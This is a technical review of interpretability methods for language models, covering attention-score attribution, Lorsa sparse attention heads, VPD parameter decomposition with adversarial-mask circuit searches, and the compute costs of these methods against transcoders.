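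This intervention was fairly selective, since it left the information on "Sally" available to everything except those scores. But it required changing 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

In the multiple-choice example, the heads involved responded to a "correct answer" latent on the tokens of option B. They gave tokens with this latent higher scores in general, and higher still when the context called for an answer. Kamath and colleagues couldn't find out how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year for the end of the Second World War, because error nodes hid the relevant inputs.

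The most surprising result came from asking Claude whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence that it did. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums. For "18+5=23", they responded to a latent for numbers five apart, and there was no clear sign that the model had calculated 23 itself. A graph with frozen attention would have missed this mechanism, because the inputs on "banana" were much the same whether or not the colour matched, and the main difference was in which heads carried them.

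The analysis explains only attention scores, whereas the attention weights also depend on the scores of competing positions. If a pair of latents adds 5 to the score of every position, the softmax cancels its effect, so researchers have to check the other positions by hand. Kamath and colleagues also didn't study the effect of word order, although the most recent "Aunt" presumably matters more than an earlier one.

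The method also uses the model's own attention heads as its units. If a behaviour uses 20 heads, researchers get 20 separate lists of latent pairs and must find the common pattern themselves. They label each head by its role on one prompt, but it may have other roles on other prompts.

### Sparse replacements for attention layers

A replacement for the attention layer could, in principle, combine what is spread over several heads. Anthropic's multi-token transcoders do this for the information that attention moves between tokens, but they reuse the original heads' attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise.

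He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, built a replacement that computes its own patterns. Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) has thousands of small heads, each of which moves a single number. Head $h$ has the activation

$$z^h_t = \sum_{t' \le t} A^h_{t,t'}\; (w_v^h \cdot x_{t'})$$

and writes it along one fixed direction. As in a transcoder, training minimises the difference from the original layer's output, and only the heads with the largest activations contribute. For Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 heads per layer, He and colleagues trained about 6,000 Lorsa heads per layer, with 64 active at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced 32 heads with about 32,000.

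About a quarter of the resulting units were spread over several of the original heads. One Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you", and two heads of the original model contribute to it almost equally. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three. In automated ratings on Pythia, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE latents.

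Lorsa is weakest at explaining the QK circuit, the hardest part of attention to explain. He et al. wanted each small head to have its own simple QK circuit, but performance dropped significantly when they reduced the number of query and key dimensions. They therefore kept the original number of dimensions and made groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share one QK circuit. Most of the Lorsa heads were also inactive. Because Lorsa is trained to replace an attention layer, it could, like a transcoder, match the layer's output with patterns the layer doesn't use.

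Researchers can nevertheless use it for circuit tracing. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs that combine Lorsa heads with transcoder latents and list the pairs of latents behind each head's attention. Users can generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead leaves the attention layer in place and looks for small subspaces in which a head's queries and keys match. Some of the subspaces it finds correspond to categories of meaning.

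### Pairs of subcomponents

Parameter decomposition needs no separate design for attention, because the query, key, value and output matrices are weight matrices like any other. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* likewise applies one method to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small.

In VPD, each query subcomponent reads one direction $v_{Q,c}$ in the residual stream. What it writes is a vector with one section for each head, $u^h_{Q,c}$, so a single subcomponent can act in all of them. Key subcomponents have the same form. Multiplying the two sums of subcomponents gives

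$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,c'} v_{Q,c}\, \Big( (u^h_{Q,c})^\top\, u^h_{K,c'} \Big)\, v_{K,c'}^\top$$

The score is therefore a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, much as Kamath and colleagues wrote it as a sum over pairs of SAE latents. In layer 1, the second of the model's four layers, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are alive, which makes 720 pairs.

This formula still lacks the distance between the two tokens. The model uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Their dot product then depends on how far apart they are. At a distance of $\tau$ tokens, a rotation matrix $R_\tau$ enters the formula, and the score becomes

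$$s^h_{t,t'} = \sum_{c,c'} \underbrace{(v_{Q,c} \cdot x_t)}_{\text{query activation}}\ \underbrace{(u^h_{Q,c})^\top R_\tau\, u^h_{K,c'}}_{\text{strength at distance } \tau}\ \underbrace{(v_{K,c'} \cdot x_{t'})}_{\text{key activation}}$$

Suppose a head has only two dimensions, both subcomponents write $(1, 0)$, and the rotation is 30 degrees per token. The pair's strength is then $\cos(30^\circ \times \tau)$, which is 0.87 at a distance of one token, 0.5 at two, 0 at three and −0.5 at four. Real heads have many pairs of dimensions that rotate at different speeds, so the combined strength can peak nearby, peak further away or hardly change with distance.

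Bushnaq and colleagues plotted these strengths for every pair in layer 1. To make them comparable, they adjusted for the lengths of the read vectors and the usual sign of each activation, then standardised the results within each head.

### Attention to the previous token

Head 1 in this layer is a typical previous-token head, with around 60% of its attention on the preceding token. Several other heads in the layer also give that token substantial weight. Based on the plot, this attention appears to have a common source, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329. They are the largest subcomponents in their matrices and are causally important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. In several heads, their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

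Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on the average attention pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues also subtracted this one pair's contribution from the scores on individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens disappeared in all the heads that had shown it. These ablations are much better evidence of shared computation than the weights alone. Most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head, but Bushnaq and colleagues call that only weak evidence, since a nonzero weight may have no effect on the attention pattern.

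The ablations establish that one pair of subcomponents is necessary for the behaviour across heads. Whether the behaviour is a single mechanism is less clear. Suppose each of the six heads had its own previous-token mechanism, and all of them read the same direction $v$ from the residual stream. Their query parts would add up to a single rank-one matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u^1 v^\top \\ \vdots \\ u^6 v^\top \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} u^1 \\ \vdots \\ u^6 \end{pmatrix} v^\top$$

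If all six mechanisms were necessary at nearly every position, nothing in VPD would favor separating them. A single subcomponent could therefore represent one shared mechanism or six similar ones. Arguably, though, parts that always work together should count as one mechanism, which is roughly how parameter decomposition defines the term.

The evidence about what the heads carry is inconclusive. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the heads' OV circuits overlap, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary. The heads read from subspaces about as similar as random ones or slightly less so, and wrote to subspaces about as similar as random ones or slightly more so. The researchers describe these effects as very weak. The measurements suggest that the heads move mostly different information from the same recent tokens, which would fit the limit on how much each head can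 carry.

Query subcomponent 316 also works with key subcomponent 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, to direct attention to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair is strongest at longer distances. Head 4 can attend to a full stop many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to closer ones. The model could use this to close brackets or track whether it is inside a quotation, though Bushnaq and colleagues didn't trace how later layers use the information.

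### The detector for "it is"

Both of these behaviours rely on a subcomponent that is almost always active. Bushnaq and colleagues also examined a more selective one, query subcomponent 308, which activates strongly on most forms of "to be" and related verbs such as "seem" and "remain". It is usually important only when the verb follows a word like "it", "there" or "here". In "she was", for example, it usually activates strongly but has no importance.

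The difference arises because the formula multiplies the query activation, the key activation and the pair's strength. Suppose the query activation on "is" is 4 and the pair's strength is 1.5. If the earlier word gives the key subcomponent an activation of 2, the pair adds 12 to the score. If that activation is 0, the pair adds nothing, and removing the query subcomponent has no effect.

Two key subcomponents provide the match. Number 218 activates on "it", and number 485 activates most strongly on "there" but also on "here" and "it". Their roles overlap, but in the phrase "make it probable", only the pair with 218 produces attention to "it". The same four value subcomponents are the most likely to be important alongside either key, and a fifth is associated only with 485. These value subcomponents seem to carry both grammatical information and content.

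The detector can mistakenly make a verb late in a text attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This supports the analysis, because a researcher who had simply assumed a sensible grammatical rule would not have predicted it. The detector's behaviour is weaker evidence that VPD can bring together computations spread over many heads, because it occurs mostly in head 3, with a smaller contribution from head 5 and almost none from the others. A study of individual heads could probably have found most of it.

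### Two ways to divide the same score

Both methods write an attention score as a sum over pairs. Circuit tracing uses pairs of SAE latents, which describe what is present at the two positions, such as a first name and a title. If 100 latents are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head. Parameter decomposition uses pairs of subcomponents, which identify the weights that respond to what is present. There are far fewer of these pairs, and the same pair can account for several heads at once, but researchers have to examine the texts on which a subcomponent is important to learn what it responds to.

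Larger models may need more pairs. Each pair of subcomponents contributes a rank-one matrix to $W_{QK}^h$, and Jermyn and colleagues couldn't closely match the attention patterns of larger models with a reasonable number of rank-one query-key pairs. Consistent with this, performance dropped when He and colleagues reduced Lorsa's query and key dimensions. VPD is less constrained, because any query subcomponent can interact with any key subcomponent and the decomposition only has to preserve the model's final output. It can therefore leave out attention that doesn't affect the prediction, as SPD did in Christensen and Smith's toy induction model.

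The two methods have also been tested in very different settings. Kamath and colleagues traced mechanisms on a handful of prompts in a production model, including an induction mechanism with steps in different layers. Bushnaq and colleagues studied three behaviours, mainly in one layer of their small model. They say they have only begun to analyse even this model, and they haven't yet studied how subcomponents in different attention layers interact.

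As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two methods on the same attention behaviour. The "it is" detector would be a good test case. Researchers could train SAEs on the four-layer model, find the pairs of latents that drive heads 3 and 5, and test which method better predicts when a verb will attend to the wrong "it".

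## How large is the circuit behind one prediction?

The attention behaviours in the four-layer model take place mainly within one layer, but predicting a word involves all four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues trace a prediction from the prompt to the output by connecting subcomponents from every layer in an attribution graph. In one prompt, "The princess lost her crown", the model must predict "her" after "lost". The circuit for this one word had 6, 14 or 150 subcomponents, depending on how they searched for it.

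### From subcomponents to a graph

Each node in the graph is a subcomponent at a token position, and its activation $a$ is the dot product of its read direction with the vector that enters its matrix. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$\text{attr}(s \to t) = \left(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\right)^{*} \times a_s \times g_s$$

The derivative measures how fast the target's activation changes as the source's grows. The star means the calculation blocks every path through other subcomponents, so the edge measures only the direct effect. The last factor, $g_s$, is the source's causal importance.

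Suppose each unit of the source's activation adds 0.5 to the target directly and another 0.3 through a third subcomponent. The ordinary derivative would be 0.8, but the edge includes only the direct 0.5. If the source has an activation of 4 and an importance of 1, the edge is 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 2. If its importance is 0, there is no edge, whatever its activation. Direct effects can skip layers, because whatever a subcomponent writes stays in the residual stream.

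The edges in a cross-layer transcoder graph are exactly linear. In VPD, the derivative passes through the model's real neurons and attention, so it is accurate only for small changes.

### Searching for the parts one word needs

About 205 subcomponents are active at an average position, and "her" depends on three positions, so this prompt probably has around 600 candidates. Many of them matter only for other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for a new set of importances that applies to this prompt and this word alone. They leave the subcomponents unchanged, start from the importances that VPD's predictor gave, and adjust them to minimise

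$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\text{masked}}(\text{her}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$$

Here $p_{\text{masked}}$ is the probability that the ablated model assigns to "her" after "lost", and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ is the importance penalty from VPD's training. A larger $\lambda$ produces a smaller graph. The subcomponents whose importance stays above 0 become the graph's nodes.

The researchers ran this search in two main ways. In the simpler one, they scaled each subcomponent by its new importance, which removed everything outside the graph. In the stricter one, they split the weight in the first term equally between random and adversarial masks.

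Making the adversary use the same masks on many texts can keep it from exploiting noise, but this isn't possible with a single prompt. Instead, the adversary can change the masks only of subcomponents that the predictor considered active on the prompt, and the others get random masks.

### "The princess lost her crown"

The target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability after each search, under three kinds of mask:

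| Masks used in the search | Subcomponents found | Scaled by importance | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | Not reported | Not reported | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Some combinations of the other subcomponents almost eliminate the prediction of "her" even while the six stay in place, so the six are not the whole mechanism. Someone who tested the six only by removing all the others, or by weakening them at random, would miss this and might even conclude that the rest of the model was a hindrance.

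The larger graph is much more robust, though its probability of 0.443 is still below the target's 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that even 150 subcomponents don't capture all the relevant computation. Their test adversary took only four steps, the same number as in the search, so a stronger one might have lowered the probability further.

The difference between 6 and 150 exaggerates the adversary's effect, because the researchers also changed the penalty $\lambda$, from 1.0 for the small graph to 0.09 for the large one. The comparison is fairer on a second prompt, where the model has to close an angle bracket. That graph had 14 subcomponents without the adversary ($\lambda = 0.1$) and 158 with it ($\lambda = 0.05$). Halving the penalty probably doesn't explain an elevenfold increase in size, so most of the difference seems to come from the stricter masks.

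### Two pathways

In the large graph, the strongest positive edges into "her" belong to two pathways. The first carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" through two subcomponents in the first MLP layer to a value subcomponent in the fourth attention layer. An output subcomponent in that layer then writes the information at "lost". The query and key subcomponents that direct this attention are important almost everywhere, so the information appears to move through the model's general attention to the previous token.

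When the researchers deleted that output subcomponent from the target model, the most likely word became "his". This is the best evidence for the pathway, because the rest of the model was still running normally. But one of the MLP subcomponents on the path has no single clear meaning. It responds to female names and passages about women, but also to other contexts, many of them scientific.

The second pathway starts at "lost". Several verb-related subcomponents in the first MLP layer activate a verb detector in the third, which activates a subcomponent that promotes pronouns. The verb detector is sensitive to context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important on the first "like" but not the second.

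The small graph does contain part of the real mechanism. Its six subcomponents are almost exactly the ones with the strongest edges in these two pathways. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost", although the probability falls to 0.275 under random masks.

The small circuit also gets one step wrong. None of its six subcomponents is a query or key subcomponent, and with all of those removed, the attention scores should be zero and every head should attend equally to "The", "princess" and "lost". The circuit then moves the gender information by averaging over the whole prompt, while the target model attends to the previous token. Averaging is good enough with three tokens, but in a long text it would dilute the information, so the small circuit would probably fail where the target model succeeds.

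### The prince

For "The prince lost his crown", the target model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The stricter search found 160 subcomponents, which give "his" a probability of 0.383 under adversarial masks. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 also appear in the prince graph at the same positions. These 95 include the verb-to-pronoun pathway but not the subcomponents that carry femaleness.

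Without the adversary, the search again found six. Four form a pathway from "prince" to "his", but they are also active in female contexts, though less often than in male ones. Running these six on the princess prompt still produced "his". The researchers suggest that the model predicts male pronouns unless something contradicts them.

That experiment is weak evidence that "his" is the default, because a circuit selected for producing "his" may produce it on any similar prompt. The deletion in the princess case is stronger evidence, because it removed the information about femaleness from an otherwise intact model, and the model then predicted "his".

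### Why a circuit can beat the model it explains

The six subcomponents are enough to raise the score of "her", but according to Bushnaq and colleagues they don't suppress pathways that would predict other words. A simplified example with two possible next words shows how this could produce the observed pattern. Suppose the six give "her" a score of 5. Elsewhere in the model, one subcomponent (the competitor) raises the score of "the" by 8, and another (the suppressor) lowers it by 6.

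| In place besides the six | Score of "the" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor and suppressor, as in the target | 2 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.99 |
| Both at half strength | 1 | 0.98 |
| Competitor only | 8 | 0.05 |
| Suppressor only | −6 | Almost 1 |

Removing both the suppressor and the competitor makes "her" more likely than in the target, and weakening both equally does little harm. An adversary would remove the suppressor and keep the competitor. A search that withstands this must include the suppressor in the graph, but it doesn't need to include the competitor, because leaving it out only makes "her" more likely. The resulting graph gives "her" a probability of almost 1, as the 150 subcomponents did.

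The 150-part graph exceeds the target model by more than the six-part graph does, probably because the objective rewards a high probability for "her" and never penalises going above 0.586. This undermines one of the paper's arguments. Bushnaq and colleagues note that graphs found without an adversary often score much better than the target model, and they take this as further confirmation that such graphs are unfaithful.

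The researchers also describe an alternative objective, which matches the target's probabilities for all possible next words at that position. It would probably add competitors of "her" to the graph as well, and a researcher would need these to explain why the model gives "her" a probability of only 58.6%.

### An ablation that one test misses

The bracket example shows that a test without an adversary can be very misleading. After "< u , v", the target gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Five of the 158 subcomponents in the graph belong to the output matrix of the second attention layer, at the position of "v". Deleting these five from the target lowers the probability to 0.015.

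The researchers then deleted them from the graph and tested what remained in two ways. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result for the target. When each remaining subcomponent was scaled by its importance instead, the probability stayed at about 1.000. The scaling test alone would make the second attention layer seem irrelevant to the prediction. That result is what one would expect if the graph contains suppressors without the competitors they act on, because ">" then has little to compete with.

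Still, a subcomponent can be necessary without carrying information about the bracket. After the deletion from the target, the most likely token was an end-of-document marker, with a probability of only 0.056. The deletion seems to have disrupted much more than the information about the open bracket. Deleting the corresponding subcomponents in the third attention layer had a more specific effect. The probability of ">" fell to 0.02, but that of a closing round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still gave substantial probability to closing a bracket.

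In the fourth attention layer, one output subcomponent seems mainly to set the usual size of the activations. Deleting it ruins the prediction, while deleting the layer's other output subcomponents in the graph only lowers the probability to 0.498. An adversarial search would keep such a subcomponent in the graph for almost any prompt.

The graph did lead to a correct prediction about the model's behaviour. None of the attention queries seemed to depend on the comma, so the researchers checked whether the model would also close the bracket straight after "u". The model did so, but with a probability of only 0.119.

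### Are published circuits too small?

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects any method that identifies a circuit by masking parts of a network without an adversary, which they say includes much of the published work on finding circuits. Like the search that found six subcomponents, earlier mask-learning methods use the learned masks directly as the ablations, so they test only one way of removing everything else, not the partial and mixed removals that VPD's rule covers.

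If a network works with only the circuit left in place, the circuit is sufficient under that ablation, but the excluded parts may still have influenced the intact network. The random-mask search also shows that adding noise to the test doesn't adequately solve this problem, at least on this prompt.

However, the evidence for the claim about other people's circuits is thin. It comes from a few prompts in one small model, decomposed by one method, and the researchers didn't run their adversary on a published circuit.

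Their small graphs may also be unusually fragile. The search could adjust hundreds of importances to raise the probability of one word on one prompt, which gave it many ways to find shortcuts like the uniform attention above. Many published circuits have to work on a whole set of examples. For instance, Arora and colleagues' neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement also worked on sentences that weren't used to select it.

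The claim about that circuit is also narrower, because it concerns only the model's preference for one verb form over another. A mechanism that suppresses unrelated words would be irrelevant by design. An adversary could probably break the circuit by choosing which neurons to remove. That would show that the other neurons matter, but the circuit's neurons could still carry most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

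### What this means for transcoder graphs

The criticism applies only indirectly to circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for most of the influence on the output, rather than searching for the smallest set of latents that can produce the answer. A latent that strongly suppresses an output in the graph counts as much as one that strongly promotes it, so the procedure has no built-in tendency to discard suppressors or to produce a graph that outperforms the model.

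A transcoder graph can still be too small. The discarded nodes each have little influence, but together they account for about a fifth of the total, and some combination of them could matter more than their individual scores suggest. The standard graph also omits influence that works by changing attention patterns.

The usual interventions don't test for these omissions. Swapping "Texas" latents for "California" ones shows that latents in the graph have the predicted effect on Claude. A transcoder graph could pass that test but fail VPD's, which uses an adversary to change what the graph leaves out and checks whether the output is preserved.

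Researchers could run a comparable test on transcoders by keeping the latents in a pruned graph at full strength and letting an optimiser scale the discarded latents and error nodes between 0 and 1. If the model's answer usually stayed the same, this would be good evidence that pruning had removed only details. Frequent changes would be harder to interpret, because error nodes correct the transcoder's mistakes and can contain anything.

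The sizes aren't comparable, because latents and subcomponents are different kinds of part. VPD's 150 also include attention subcomponents, which a standard transcoder graph doesn't have.

### Is the small circuit a worse explanation?

A defender of small circuits could reply that nobody understands the larger graph anyway. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't attempt to understand all 150 subcomponents, and their explanation consists mostly of the same two pathways that the simpler search found. Those pathways explain most of why the model chose "her" over "his".

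This is a good defence of short explanations, but it doesn't make the simpler search a reliable way to find them. The large graph shows which two pathways are strongest and also that much else contributes to the prediction. The small graph by itself suggests that nothing else is needed, and it leaves out the attention step that the target uses.

The difference matters most for edits. In the two-word example, deleting the suppressor from the target would make "the" the most likely word, but a researcher with only the small circuit would expect the deletion to change nothing.

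One could also object that suppression isn't part of the mechanism for "her". A model that predicts one word has to make thousands of others less likely, and a list of everything that does so would be long and mostly uninteresting. Whether to include suppressors depends on the question. They matter for explaining why "her" is more likely than every alternative, but much less for explaining how the model identifies a princess as female.

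The more serious problem is that testing against an adversary doesn't separate suppressors that matter in normal operation from those that matter only in contrived combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role because the search would otherwise have removed them, but the search showed only that removing them would hurt the prediction under some combination of masks.

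A simple follow-up would be to delete each of the 150 subcomponents from the target model individually and record the change in the probability of "her". If most deletions had a clear effect, the mechanism would be that large. If only a dozen did, the rest would mainly be there to protect against the adversary, although some might be backups for each other, which single deletions can't reveal. The researchers report single deletions for only a few subcomponents.

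The size of the circuit therefore depends on the penalty, the strength of the adversary, and whether the goal is to produce one word or to match the whole prediction. A size is informative only when those choices are stated with it, but six is too few for a complete account.

### Influence is not function

Even a complete attribution graph wouldn't explain how the model computes its answer. An edge shows how much one part influenced another on one prompt, not the function that connects them. Suppose two sources both have an activation of 1, and compare a target that adds them with one that multiplies them:

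| | Edge from the first source | Edge from the second source | Target's activation if the second source is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = a + b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $t = a \times b$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two graphs have identical edges, but the targets respond differently to a change. Products like this are common in attention, where queries multiply keys and attention weights multiply values.

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish an attribution graph from a computational graph, which would specify each of these functions and let someone calculate the output without the original model. Transcoder graphs have the same limitation because they rely on frozen values and errors from a run of the target model, which a researcher has to repeat for every new prompt. Researchers can also average VPD's edges over a dataset, but the average still doesn't specify the functions.

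For VPD, many of the missing functions are simple. The query, key, value and first MLP matrices read from the residual stream, so apart from normalisation, their subcomponents add up what earlier subcomponents wrote to it. The functions are more difficult for the second MLP matrix, which comes after the neurons, and the attention output matrix, which comes after the softmax.

Any two subcomponents of the first MLP matrix could interact at the neurons. To estimate how often they do, Bushnaq and colleagues multiplied how strongly the two connect to the same neurons by how much they are active at the same positions, both measured relative to one of the subcomponents. An overlap of 0.5 in the neurons and 0.1 in the positions gives an interaction score of 0.05. A subcomponent's score with itself is 1. Most scores were far below 1, and many of the large ones were within groups of related subcomponents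 or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others.

A plausible reason is that if a layer handles unrelated tasks, such as recalling a city and adding months, interactions between them would cause errors, so training should discourage such interactions. But the score is crude and doesn't measure how much an interaction changes the output. The second MLP layer had particularly many interactions, which the researchers suspect is a sign that VPD decomposed it badly.

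Gradients are also misleading when a head's attention is saturated, meaning that one position already receives almost all of it. The edges from the query and key subcomponents then look weak, even if deleting those subcomponents would redirect the attention completely. APD's attributions have the same problem.

In VPD, this distorts the edges but not the choice of nodes, because the search selects nodes by ablation. A standard transcoder graph has no edges of this kind.

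## Cost, scale and practical use

The circuits for "her" and for the closing bracket come from a model far smaller than any that people use. Researchers have traced circuits with transcoders in much larger models, including a commercial one. These are the largest target models that researchers using each approach had reported by October 2026:

| Method | Target model | What the method covers |
|---|---|---|
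| CLT | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size not public) | All MLP layers |
| CLT with public weights | Qwen3-8B-Base, 36 layers | All MLP layers |
| VPD | Four-layer model, 28 million weights decomposed | All attention and MLP matrices |
| Targeted parameter decomposition | 12-layer model, 85 million weights | Mechanisms for two prompts |
| Cao and colleagues' method | GPT-2 small, 85 million weights | All 72 attention and MLP matrices |
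| Cao and colleagues' method | Qwen-3-8B | One matrix |

VPD has decomposed 28 million weights, and the MLP layers of Qwen3-8B-Base alone have almost 200 times as many. The decomposition in the last row is smaller than a reader might expect from the model's name, because it covers only one matrix of about 17 million weights, fewer than VPD has decomposed.

Cao and colleagues decomposed GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts, a substantial increase in scale. They used the decomposition to study a well-known circuit that picks the right name to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found parts that correspond to known steps of the circuit, and deleting one pair of query and key parts from the weights largely removed the attention pattern that depends on that pair.

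A variant of VPD takes less compute to train because it drops two of VPD's requirements. Its parts don't have to add up to the weights, and the output doesn't have to stay the same when inactive parts are ablated in any combination. Each part is active when its paired latent is active in a sparse autoencoder trained alongside it, and the active parts have to reproduce the output of the weight matrix they belong to. Training therefore needs no repeated passes through the rest of the model, but it also never tests whether the inactive parts are harmless.

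### What VPD costs

With the settings that Bushnaq and colleagues published, VPD starts each layer with 6,656 MLP subcomponents of 3,840 numbers each and 3,072 attention subcomponents of 1,536 numbers each. Over four layers, that gives a rough estimate of 121 million numbers.

The network that predicts causal importance is larger, with about 539 million weights. Its core, eight transformer layers of width 2,048, has about 403 million. The input map from the target's 27,648 activations adds 57 million, and the output map to the 38,912 importances adds 80 million. In total, VPD trains about 660 million parameters to explain 28 million weights, or about 23 for every weight.

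The adversary also uses memory. It has about 1.28 billion values for 64 texts of 512 tokens, and its optimiser stores two running averages for each value, for a total of about 3.8 billion numbers.

Running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Passing gradients back through a weight takes two more, and learning that weight takes another two. On this basis, one training step costs roughly the following:

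| Work in one training step | Weights involved | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Running the target model for comparison | 67 million | 0.1 billion |
| Running and training the importance network | 539 million | 3.2 billion |
| One pass with random masks | 188 million | 1.0 billion |
| Three passes for the adversary | 188 million each | 2.5 billion |

The 188 million figure covers the subcomponents, the remainders and the matrix that scores the vocabulary. Two of the adversary's three passes only improve its masks, and the third also trains the decomposition.

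Decomposing the model took about 7 billion operations per token in total, or $9 \times 10^{19}$ over the 13.1 billion tokens used for the decomposition. Training the target model took about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, on 52 billion tokens. The decomposition therefore took about four times as much compute as the original training, not counting attention scores, the overhead of masking, or the runs that Bushnaq and colleagues needed to find good settings.

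### Which costs have to grow

Consider a model with ten times as many layers as the four-layer one, each ten times as wide. It would have 28 billion weights in the decomposed matrices, a thousand times as many. Keeping the same proportion of subcomponents to matrix size gives these figures:

| Numbers to store | Four-layer model | Model with 28 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents | 121 million | 121 billion |
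| Importance network, core unchanged | 539 million | 14 billion |
| Importance network, core enlarged in proportion | 539 million | 539 billion |
| Adversary's values | 1.28 billion | 128 billion |

The total size of the subcomponents has to grow with the target model for them to account for all its weights. A square matrix of full rank needs at least as many rank-one subcomponents as it has rows, and even at that minimum they contain twice as many numbers as the matrix. VPD started with more than the minimum and ended with about a quarter of its subcomponents alive, so some saving is possible, but not enough to stop the total from growing with the target.

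The importance network might grow much more slowly. The size of its input and output maps depends on the number of activations and subcomponents, which rises a hundredfold here rather than a thousandfold. The size of its core is a design choice, but Bushnaq and colleagues recommend making it wider than the target and between half and twice as deep, which would make it grow almost as fast as the target. They haven't studied the core's depth closely, and nobody has established how small the core can be.

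The adversary can also save memory by sharing its values across texts, as it does in the evaluation, because it then stores far fewer numbers. But Bushnaq and colleagues expect deeper models to need more adversarial steps, and each step requires another pass through the whole model.

VPD can't skip inactive subcomponents during training, because its ablation tests run the model with those subcomponents at random or adversarial strengths. A transcoder's inactive latents contribute exactly zero, so the software can skip them.

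A larger decomposition may still be possible despite these figures. If 13.1 billion tokens were still enough, decomposing the 28-billion-weight model would take about $9 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Training such a model on 10 trillion tokens would take about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$, so the decomposition would need about 5% as much compute. The fourfold ratio above is partly due to how little text the small model was trained on. But a larger model has more rare mechanisms, and nobody knows how many tokens VPD would need to find them.

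### What transcoders cost

A CLT has a decoder matrix for every pair of a layer and a later layer, plus one for each layer's own output. With $L$ layers, the number of decoder matrices is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + L = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

A CLT needs 10 decoders for four layers, 136 for 16 and 666 for 36, while a set of PLTs needs only one per layer. Doubling a model's depth roughly quadruples the number of decoders in a CLT but only doubles the number of subcomponents in VPD, so VPD scales better than a full CLT in this respect. If a CLT for the model in the table above had ten times as many latents per layer as one for the four-layer model, it would need 8,200 times as many decoder weights.

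Draye and colleagues trained their CLT on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours using eight H100 chips, or 136 chip-hours. The CLT has about 20 billion weights, roughly 25 for every weight in the MLP layers it replaces, which is close to VPD's ratio of 23. Without shortcuts, training would take about 122 billion operations per token and $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ in total, less than half as many as VPD needed for a far smaller model.

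Most of that advantage comes from training on only 300 million tokens. VPD takes less than twice as many operations per token and per weight explained as this CLT. Draye and colleagues also speed up the CLT by looking up only the decoder vectors of active latents once few enough latents are active. They also save time by storing and reusing Llama's activations, which would take about 20 terabytes uncompressed and about 4 compressed. Even so, they list the memory and compute that CLTs need as an unsolved problem.

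PLTs take less compute to train. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B in about 140 hours on an H200 chip, or 28 hours each. The researchers spent about 300 hours on a single layer of the same model, including experiments with different settings. Finding good settings can therefore take longer than the final training. This probably matters even more for VPD, because its losses interact and every trial has to run the adversary.

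### Is parameter decomposition ready for larger models?

VPD's developers announced it in a forum post, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) also published as a recording. They called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". In the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious. They think the method will probably need further improvement as it is applied to larger models and unforeseen problems appear, and that key parts may need rethinking.

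The cost estimate doesn't rule out using VPD on a model ten or a hundred times larger, and VPD tolerates spare capacity, so researchers don't need to know the number of mechanisms in advance. But whether VPD is ready for such models also depends on how good the decomposition would be. The existing decomposition breaks down under 160 steps of adversarial optimisation. For a new model, researchers may have to adjust six settings, three of which usually need extensive tuning. When Cao and colleagues tried VPD on single matrices of larger models, perhaps with poor settings, most of its parts were uninterpretable.

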